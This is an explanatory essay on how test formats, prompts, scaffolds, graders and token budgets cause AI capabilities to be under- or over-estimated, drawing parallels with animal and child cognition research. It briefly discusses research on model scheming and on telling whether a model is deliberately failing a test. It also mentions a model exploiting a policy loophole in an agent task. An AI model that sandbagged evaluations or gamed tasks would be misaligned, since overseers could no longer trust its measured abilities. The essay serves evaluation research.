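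The researchers gave children a similar test. Four-year-olds failed, and only about half of the six- and eight-year-olds succeeded. Without those results, someone might have taken the first failure in Leipzig as evidence that chimpanzees lack an insight that comes easily to people.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Researchers can also credit an animal with an ability it lacks, and systematically varying the test conditions can expose these false successes as well as false failures. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner. People had been giving Hans tiny signals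 without realising it, and he stopped tapping when he noticed them.

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain what it did.

Colombo and Scarf give an example where a simple explanation does surprisingly well. An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. Most animals choose B, as if they had worked out the order of the whole list. But suppose that an animal treats the new pair as B and C a third of the time, as C and D a third of the time, and as unfamiliar the rest of the time. It will choose B in the first case, avoid D in the second and guess in the third:

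1/3 + 1/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6, or about 83%

Many animals choose B about that often. The calculation doesn't prove that they use this method, but it makes a score of 83% weak evidence that they have put the list in order.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that caution in only one direction is also a bias. One form of it, which he calls "anthropofabulation", is judging animals against an exaggerated picture of how people think. For example, researchers tested whether chimpanzees that solved the trap-tube task understood the trap by turning it upside down, which made it harmless. A chimpanzee that kept avoiding it seemed to be following a rule without understanding the trap. But Völter and Call report that human adults also tended to avoid the harmless trap. The control was therefore unfair to chimpanzees, unless the adults also failed to understand the trap.

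A simpler explanation is most convincing when it predicts something that an explanation crediting the animal with more understanding doesn't. Povinelli's list of rules, for example, correctly predicted that his chimpanzees would beg from a person with closed eyes. Without such a prediction, following Morgan's canon, which favors the simpler explanation, is only a choice about which mistake to risk. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the more serious mistake may be to underestimate the model.

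### Bringing these methods to AI

Voudouris and colleagues recommend that AI researchers guard against both errors by checking for other explanations of a success and by considering what a particular system may find difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In their animal example, an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows a dog the empty container. Dogs often searched in the wrong place, so researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the container had distracted the dogs.

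They compare this with language models that made mistakes when adding long numbers. A single token may combine several digits, and the models did much better when researchers reduced this problem. Conversely, some image classifiers matched people at naming objects in photographs, but changes too small for a person to notice made their accuracy collapse, so their high scores didn't mean they recognised objects the way people do.

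Another precaution is to give the test to people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people samples from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that judged these remarks exactly as people do would have scored poorly. Ying and colleagues limit their advice to tests of human-like thinking, where people's own answers are an obvious standard.

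Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in 2025 that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, risks repeating the mistakes of the ape-language projects of the 1960s and 1970s. Those projects relied heavily on striking anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe is said to have signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or just signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

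This warning applies more to claims about a model's motives than to claims about what it can produce. If a model writes an exploit, a tester can run it, and one that works shows that the model can sometimes write them. But if a model fails a test and its written reasoning seems to describe failing on purpose, one transcript doesn't establish that it did. The tester also needs to change the supposed motive, for instance by removing any hint that a high score would have bad consequences for the model, and see whether the score goes up.

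## How prompts and answer formats change what language models show

Wellman and colleagues checked whether easier false-belief tests help younger children more than older ones, and found that they didn't. Hu and Frank looked for the same pattern in language models, using size and length of training in place of age. Small models should do badly in any format if they lack the abilities being tested, but they should gain the most from an easier format if the format is part of why they fail.

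### Hu and Frank's experiments

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The experiment covered four abilities, each in two formats:

| Ability | Harder format | Easier format | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Write the digits missing from a grid | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
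| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and a tempting wrong one | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the probability of the next word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In one reflective-reasoning problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

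The demand gap is the difference in score between the two formats. Hu and Frank mostly measured it in log odds. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

demand gap = ln[p_easy / (1 − p_easy)] − ln[p_hard / (1 − p_hard)]

Suppose a small model scores 80% in the easier format and 50% in the harder one. Its odds are 4 and 1, so its gap is ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. A larger model that scores 95% and 90% has odds of 19 and 9, and a gap of 0.75. The gap also shrinks in percentage points, from 30 to 5, but the two measures can rank models differently near the top of the scale. A model that scores 99% and 95% has a gap of only 4 points, but its log-odds gap is 1.65, larger than the small model's. A score of 0% or 100% makes the log-odds gap infinite, which happened with the smallest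 Pythia model on the reasoning problems.

For word prediction, Hu and Frank compared log probabilities instead, since there was no list of answers to mark right or wrong.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger in all four tests. The main exception was Pythia, whose gaps stayed roughly level from 1 to 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the Pythia models were trained on only about 207 billion tokens, while the OLMo, Gemma and Llama 2 models were trained on at least 2 trillion. On grammar, the gap was also fairly flat for OLMo, and neither OLMo nor Pythia did much better than chance when asked which sentence was better.

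Guessing could explain some of these results. A model that can't solve the coat problem will still score about 50% when choosing between two answers, but might be right only 2% of the time when it has to write the answer. Its demand gap would be 3.9, far larger than a good model's, even though it has no hidden ability. On the reasoning problems, the small models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one, but would usually have written something else. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the small models were better at reasoning and just couldn't show it.

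The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both formats. If a model scores well above 50% when the tester compares probabilities but about 50% when the tester asks a question, it can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the question fails to reveal this. The grammar test is therefore the experiment's cleanest evidence of masked competence, although its evidence that the gap shrinks as models get larger is the weakest of the three significant results.

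Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points during its training, on analogy and word prediction. In both, the easier format gave better results earlier, and the interaction between format and training was significant. The probability the model gave to the right next word soon levelled off when they measured it directly, but kept rising when they asked the model a question about the next word. Someone who only asked questions would have thought the model was still learning to predict words, when most of the later improvement was in answering questions about them.

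When evaluators use small models or early checkpoints to forecast when a dangerous ability will appear, a demanding test will make the ability seem to arrive later than it does. But an ability that shows up only in an easy format, such as forced choice, may be of little use to an attacker. Someone who needs a model to supply a missing step in a recipe can't include the right step in a list of options, because they don't know it. A high forced-choice score is therefore stronger evidence that further training could bring out the knowledge than it is that anyone can already use it.

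### Whether the model has understood the task

People in experiments usually get instructions and practice, but models often get neither. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested models on nested sentences such as "The nurse that the dogs near the gate chase is tired", where the model has to choose "chase" over "chases". The models did worse than chance on the hardest ones, and worse than people. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received training first. When he put a few examples in the models' prompt, which was still less preparation than the people had received, large models did better than the people. They also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people. Lampinen then reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have beaten chance on the hardest sentences at the start of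 the experiment either.

A similar question came up about memory. In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, which an earlier study took as a sign of limited working memory. In 2025, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis gave the task to a range of open models and found that the failures came at least partly from not understanding the instructions or losing track of them as the letters went by. In a 3-back test, a model that compares each letter with the one just before it will score low however good its memory is.

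Models can also differ in how much they have practised a type of test. A developer might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because popular benchmarks use that format, without including the benchmarks' actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, studied the effect of this kind of practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This advantage largely disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

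Safety decisions often depend on comparing models, and the comparison is fairer when the models have had equal preparation. For example, a developer may argue that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it scores no higher than an old one. But if only the old model had practised the test's format, equal scores would suggest that the new model is more capable. Giving both models the same practice before the test would help reveal this difference. It still wouldn't show how dangerous either model is, because the practice might be too little to bring out everything they can do.

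### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, discs of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the bottom disc, the solver has to move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it afterward. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A model that has to write out every move may reach its output limit before finishing, even if it can work out the correct moves.

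In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each puzzle size 25 times and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

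The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Its strongest point was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple researchers had tested such cases and counted them as failures.

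Lawsen's point about output length was weaker, because most of the models collapsed before nine discs, as Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version of the reply. At about ten tokens per move, twelve discs need 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit rules out only puzzles with thirteen or more discs. Lawsen suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

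Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right, though he ran few trials. This spares the model from writing out every move, but it may also remove the need to reason, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recite from memory. A better test would change the rules a little, or start with the discs scattered over all three pegs.

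The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and knew that it was full of errors. Claude Opus had written most of it. But the River Crossing objection was correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs.

They also gave good evidence that output length wasn't the main problem. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. Running out of room would cut an answer short, but it wouldn't make a model put a large disc on a small one. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested up to eight discs and reports that no answer was cut off.

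Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs.

River Crossing results changed greatly when the test included only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 trips, but the solution is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, puzzles which have few solutions. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models in the Apple study had failed. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, so output length could not explain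 the earlier failures, which turned out to reflect a limit of those particular models.

If a model fails the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs even when it works in small steps, it might not understand the puzzle, or it might understand it and make occasional slips. Slips alone can look like a collapse in ability. A solver that understands the puzzle equally well at every size but gets each move wrong 1% of the time will finish seven discs 28% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts.

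This simple model assumes that slips are independent, which Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found didn't fit real models well. They proposed that small errors build up as the model processes a long sequence, until one grows large enough to change the output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, which reflects the level of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

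accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

To test this on the Hanoi puzzle, Raju and Netrapalli gave three models a simple rule for finding each move and shuffled the labels on the discs so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted the results. Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying the method made no difference, and took this as a sign that the models couldn't follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the failures to noise. A good fit doesn't prove that their mechanism is right. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it fitted once they made the model use a fixed method.

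They also found a prompt that reduced the errors. For multiplication, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial, so that every digit was labeled with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. An evaluator who had used the ordinary prompt for both would have ranked the models correctly but badly underestimated what Flash could do.

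If the problem is occasional slips, checking each move should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by requesting one move at a time and choosing each move by a vote among several answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't use voting to catch mistakes, which may explain why small steps alone didn't help them.

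Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for each puzzle and asked for single moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. In Checkers Jumping, where red and blue pieces have to swap sides, most moves were just as easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting chose the wrong move. With 13 pieces of each colour, the model never solved the puzzle this way. When Pushkin and Abbé had it plan eight moves ahead at difficult points and combined the overlapping plans, it succeeded 76% of the time.

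When the model made mistakes on those hard moves, it had usually chosen the right move but left out a piece when it wrote out the new board, which contained a long row of Rs. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces, but they didn't try it. If numbering prevented these mistakes, much of the apparent failure to solve the puzzle would have been a failure to copy the board correctly.

In Blocks World, the fourth Apple puzzle, the prompt asked for the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, but the grader accepted any valid way. Lawsen pointed out that a computer can easily find a reasonably short solution, while finding the shortest can be extremely hard. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a much harder problem than the one the researchers graded. Newer models seem to have little trouble with this type of puzzle. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models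 on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at it, including on some versions where standard planning programs fail.

The Apple study supports a narrower claim than its title makes. The models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long, exact sequences of moves, even when given the method, and the output limit wasn't the main reason. Sharp drops also persist in some later models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found them across nine puzzles in a group that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually and that a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern-matching. But they also give a formula in which small, constant errors produce a sudden collapse, so we can't tell from the collapse which explanation is right.

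Whether the remaining limit matters for safety depends on the task. One illegal move spoils a whole Tower of Hanoi solution, and a model writing out the list of moves gets no warning when it makes one. But an attacker's program usually produces an error message when something goes wrong.

### When the supposedly easier format gives a lower score

Hu and Frank classed forced choice as the less demanding format, and the evidence often supports them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell by an average of about 25 percentage points when researchers removed the answer options. But some of that drop comes from losing options that gave the answer away. Gringras also cites a study that found that the options in many multiple-choice questions reveal a lot about the answer.

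Gringras's own experiments mostly measured safety behaviour, such as whether a model shows social bias or flatters the user, so a higher score usually means that a model is better behaved, not more capable. He gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the score by 19.6 points on a test of flattery and by 4.8 points on a test of bias. It lowered the score by 9.2 points on MMLU, which measures knowledge, and made no significant difference on a set of factual questions about AI.

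Some of these differences may come from the grading. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free answers. Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keyword would have changed four of his five exploratory findings, reversing some.

Answer formats can also change without the evaluator noticing. In a larger experiment with six models, Gringras used a scaffold that split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their replies. Splitting the question usually removed the answer options, so the copies answered an open question. The combined safety score fell by 7.3 points, but the effect varied widely. On the flattery test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A different scaffold, which gave every copy the whole question, barely changed the results. When the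 answers were open-ended, the models gave 837 good responses out of 1,100 with that scaffold and 843 without it.

Forced choice can be harder than producing an answer when the wrong options are plausible. Hu and Frank mention work by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that this was because the researchers had deliberately picked misleading alternatives. A model might write a sound laboratory protocol and still fail to pick it out from three versions with subtle mistakes. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice test would then underestimate the help the model could give.

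Other attempts to make a task easier have backfired too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Hanoi puzzle together, and the pair began to struggle at only four discs. They rarely made illegal moves but got stuck in loops. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 did better on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles when it could write several moves at once than when it had to write one at a time. On the easiest puzzles in the Apple study, models did as well or better without written reasoning.

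Evaluators have to try several formats instead of deciding in advance which one is easiest. If they report the best result, they should check it on new questions, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in all of ten formats and each test has 100 questions. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 58%.

### Whether the gap closes in stronger models

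Hu and Frank's largest model had 70 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. Current models are far more capable, and it would be reasonable to expect them to cope with an awkward question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested 12 models on engineering problems, mostly in October 2026. One type of problem described a steel beam and a load. The model had to calculate four quantities and label its reply "solved" or "cannot solve". In half of the problems, the beam would have collapsed under the load, so one of the four quantities didn't exist and the right label was "cannot solve". In separate questions, the models only had to calculate a physical limit, such as the load at which a beam collapses. These are some of the results:

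| Model | Calculated the limit precisely enough | Solved the possible beams | Rejected the impossible beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

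When Yang and Wang wrote new problems and asked only whether the beam could bear the load, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible beam and none of the possible ones, so they can't have passed by saying no to everything. They had accepted some of the same impossible beams when they had to give a full answer. The last column alone therefore understates Opus 5's ability to recognise an impossible beam.

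Part of the problem was that a single label had to cover four answers, three of which were still valid, so "solved" was an understandable choice. Yang and Wang tried a separate label for each answer, which helped on the original beams but not consistently on the new ones. The original problems were also ambiguous about the beam's strength at one of its supports, and on the more generous reading, only 6 of the 20 supposedly impossible beams were impossible. When they removed this ambiguity, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20. In 13 of the other 16 replies, it stated that the load was too great but still labelled the problem "solved".

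Opus 5 had a demand gap on these problems and Opus 5.5 did not, although both could calculate the limits. This fits Hu and Frank's prediction that task demands affect better models less. But Opus 5 is far more capable than any model they tested, and its score still went from almost zero to perfect when the question changed. General capability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a demand gap on a particular test.

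The gap may also close faster on public benchmarks than on dangerous-capability tests. Developers can train models on the formats that popular benchmarks use, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed. Evaluators often write dangerous-capability tests themselves and keep them secret, so a model may first encounter the answer format during the test.

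## How tools, budgets and graders change what agents show

A confusing answer format affects a test question once, but an agent may face the same kind of obstacle at every step of a task. Suppose a hacking task takes 20 steps, each requiring a command with exact syntax. An agent that always solves the underlying problem but gets the syntax right on 97% of steps will finish 0.97^20 of its attempts, or about 54%. At 99%, it will finish about 82%. An evaluator comparing these two agents might attribute the gap to hacking skill, although both are equally good at hacking.

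The calculation assumes that one bad command ruins the attempt, but many scaffolds return an error message and let the agent try again. If the second try also works 97% of the time, the agent finishes about 98% of its attempts. Retries only fix random slips, though. An agent that has misunderstood one of its tools will misuse it every time and fail every task that needs it. Some mistakes are also permanent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents change their environment as they work, so an early mistake can spoil later steps.

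The success rates for different obstacles multiply in the same way. If a task has five independent obstacles and an agent gets past each one 90% of the time, it completes the task 59% of the time. Removing one obstacle raises the score to 66%, while removing all five raises it to 100%. Developmental psychologists often changed one thing at a time to find out why a child was failing a task. An evaluator who does this with an agent may see a gain of seven points, decide that the obstacle was minor and conclude that the remaining failures show a lack of capability.

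### Missing tools

Some of the largest gains on record come from an early cyber benchmark, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests on programs that mishandle memory. In Meta's paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests and 0.24 on the advanced memory-corruption tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, then gave the model a set of tools in a project called Naptime, to see whether it could work as systematically as a human security researcher. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and 0.76 on the same tests with these tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*. If the scores are success rates, its odds of success on the memory-corruption tests rose tenfold.

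The first scores understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do on these puzzles, and anyone who had seen only those scores could have concluded that it was nearly useless for this work. Real attackers have tools, so the second scores are the relevant ones under most threat models. But the Project Zero researchers warned that the tests were much easier than real vulnerability research, because every program contained a bug and the model could always reach it from the command line. A perfect score would therefore overstate what the model could do with real software.

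Comparisons like this one are fair only if the tasks stay the same. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. Each puzzle consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Palisade Research fixed some technical faults in the test software and left out some puzzles that nobody could solve, as Google DeepMind had done. These changes were sensible, but they make new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose an agent solves 60 of the 100 puzzles and 15 of the others are impossible. Leaving out the impossible ones raises its score from 60% to 71%.

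### Scaffolds and graders

CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can get the code behind a published paper working, is a more recent example. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that the model did far better when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of the maintainers' scaffold. It did better still after he fixed some grading errors. The maintainers spent three days checking his results and then declared the benchmark solved.

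Anthropic reported a final score of 95%. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were ambiguous. Some tasks also involved randomness, so no agent could have reproduced their expected answers exactly.

The website Aigazine reports a score of 78% for the new scaffold with the old automatic grading. If that is right, the scaffold accounted for 36 points of the increase and the change in grading for 17, though each made the odds of success roughly five times higher.

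The order of the repairs also affects how important each one looks. On these figures, the grader accepted about 82% of the answers that the reviewers considered right. If it had accepted the same share with the old scaffold, fixing the grader first would have raised the score from 42% to about 51%. The gain would have been only nine points because the agent reached fewer right answers with that scaffold, which left fewer for the grader to wrongly reject.

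The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers had a good reason to use their own scaffold. They set up the leaderboard partly because hardly anyone compared models on the same benchmark with the same scaffold. But identical conditions can be unfair, as in comparisons of apes with children. Opus 4.5 did much better in a scaffold from its developer, and testing every model in a single scaffold would have hidden this.

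Graders can lower a model's score for following instructions. METR found that the instructions for several tasks in its time-horizon benchmark were to reach a certain score, while the grader required agents to exceed it. Anthropic reports that this lowered the scores of models like Claude, which did what the task asked, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed both the model's success and its ability to find loopholes, and that ability may be more worrying.

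### Too little time with the model

Evaluators often have little time to find faults like these before a release. In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. It found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. A little work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

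The finding about the best public model is therefore weaker than it sounds. METR had had more time to learn to get good results from older models, so equal scores could have meant the new models were better. Anyone wanting to misuse o1-preview after its release would also have had far more than ten days to improve a scaffold.

A short testing period is much less of a problem when the model succeeds. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of that model from 10 to 13 November and found that it could break into the institute's hardest simulated network. If the model had failed throughout those four days, the institute could have drawn only a much weaker conclusion about its ability.

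Longer tasks make the problem worse. The median time to break in was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but they can't learn from an attempt until it has made some progress. Four days would have allowed only about two full rounds with GPT-6 Astra, enough to change the scaffold once and see whether it helped.

### Token budgets

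Most evaluators stop an agent after a set number of tokens or turns. Until late 2025, these limits rarely made much difference, because models tended to get stuck and extra tokens were mostly wasted. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that this had changed. UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns.

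The agents in UK AISI's experiment also had a tool for condensing the record of their earlier work, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Without it, they might have lost the record of what they had tried long before they ran out of tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

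Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If each doubling adds four points, raising a score by 20 points takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. UK AISI spent an average of about $10 per attempt at the 50-million-token limit, so an attempt with 32 times the tokens would cost about $320. That is expensive for an institute that has to run hundreds of attempts, but not for a criminal with one valuable target.

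Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at $1 each produce two successes, 100 at $10 produce 40, and 100 at $60 produce 45. The cost per success is $50, $25 and about $133, so the $10 budget is the most economical. But it produces five fewer successes than the $60 budget, and some of those five may be on tasks the model can solve only with the larger budget. An evaluator can use the budget with the lowest cost per success to estimate what an attack is likely to cost, but needs a larger one to support a claim that the model can't do something.

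In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported similar gains outside cybersecurity. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and larger budgets also helped on maths and academic questions. The biggest effect was on the time horizon for cyber tasks, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

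Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on something a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, and evaluators could not have told which of them were capable of the attack.

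The token budget also changed how fast models seemed to improve. Over the year before the study, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A time horizon that seemed to double every eight months at the lower budget would double every five months at the higher one. A forecast based on the lower-budget tests would give too late a date for a dangerous level of ability, and the error would grow with every new model.

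Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. METR's results suggest these gains may not extend to all software tasks. Biology tests based on written answers may therefore be less sensitive to the token budget than cyber tests, although this may not hold for an agent that can run simulations or search the literature.

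### Machine resources

The computer an agent works on can also limit it. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* compares six machine settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on technical tasks such as building software. Anthropic's engineers found a gap of 6 percentage points in scores between the most and least generous settings (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Resources beyond that helped agents solve problems they couldn't solve before.

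For a cyber threat model, it hardly matters whether the second effect counts as removing an obstacle, like the first, or as giving the agent extra help, because an attacker can rent a bigger computer.

Chance alone can also produce a difference of up to about six points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. Scores varied even at the setting meant to make a model's choices as predictable as possible. Repeating the test averages out this variation but doesn't remove the effect of a memory shortage.

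Tight resource limits can also make a task look impossible. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Some had limits that stopped valid solutions from finishing, some depended on outside software that had since changed, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. After the repairs, no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

### Taking the coding out of a research test

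Evaluators can sometimes design a test that avoids an auxiliary demand. An AI system that does AI research has to choose good experiments and write the code for them, so a low score on an ordinary research test could come from bad ideas or bad programming. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure only how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single powerful graphics processor and reports the result. The Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is the Researcher. The Researcher can't run experiments itself or look at the Coder's code. Two other models check the messages between the Researcher and the Coder.

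Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks with the same Coder. They scored each model by how much computing time it needed to match the best expert's result, so a model that needed 20 hours when the expert needed 40 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among 20 models, with an average score of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Dividing the work removes one demand but adds another, because the Researcher has to explain every experiment to someone else and sees only part of what happened. To check whether this held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 as the Researcher. The difference is small but very uncertain, since the ratio between the two scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67.

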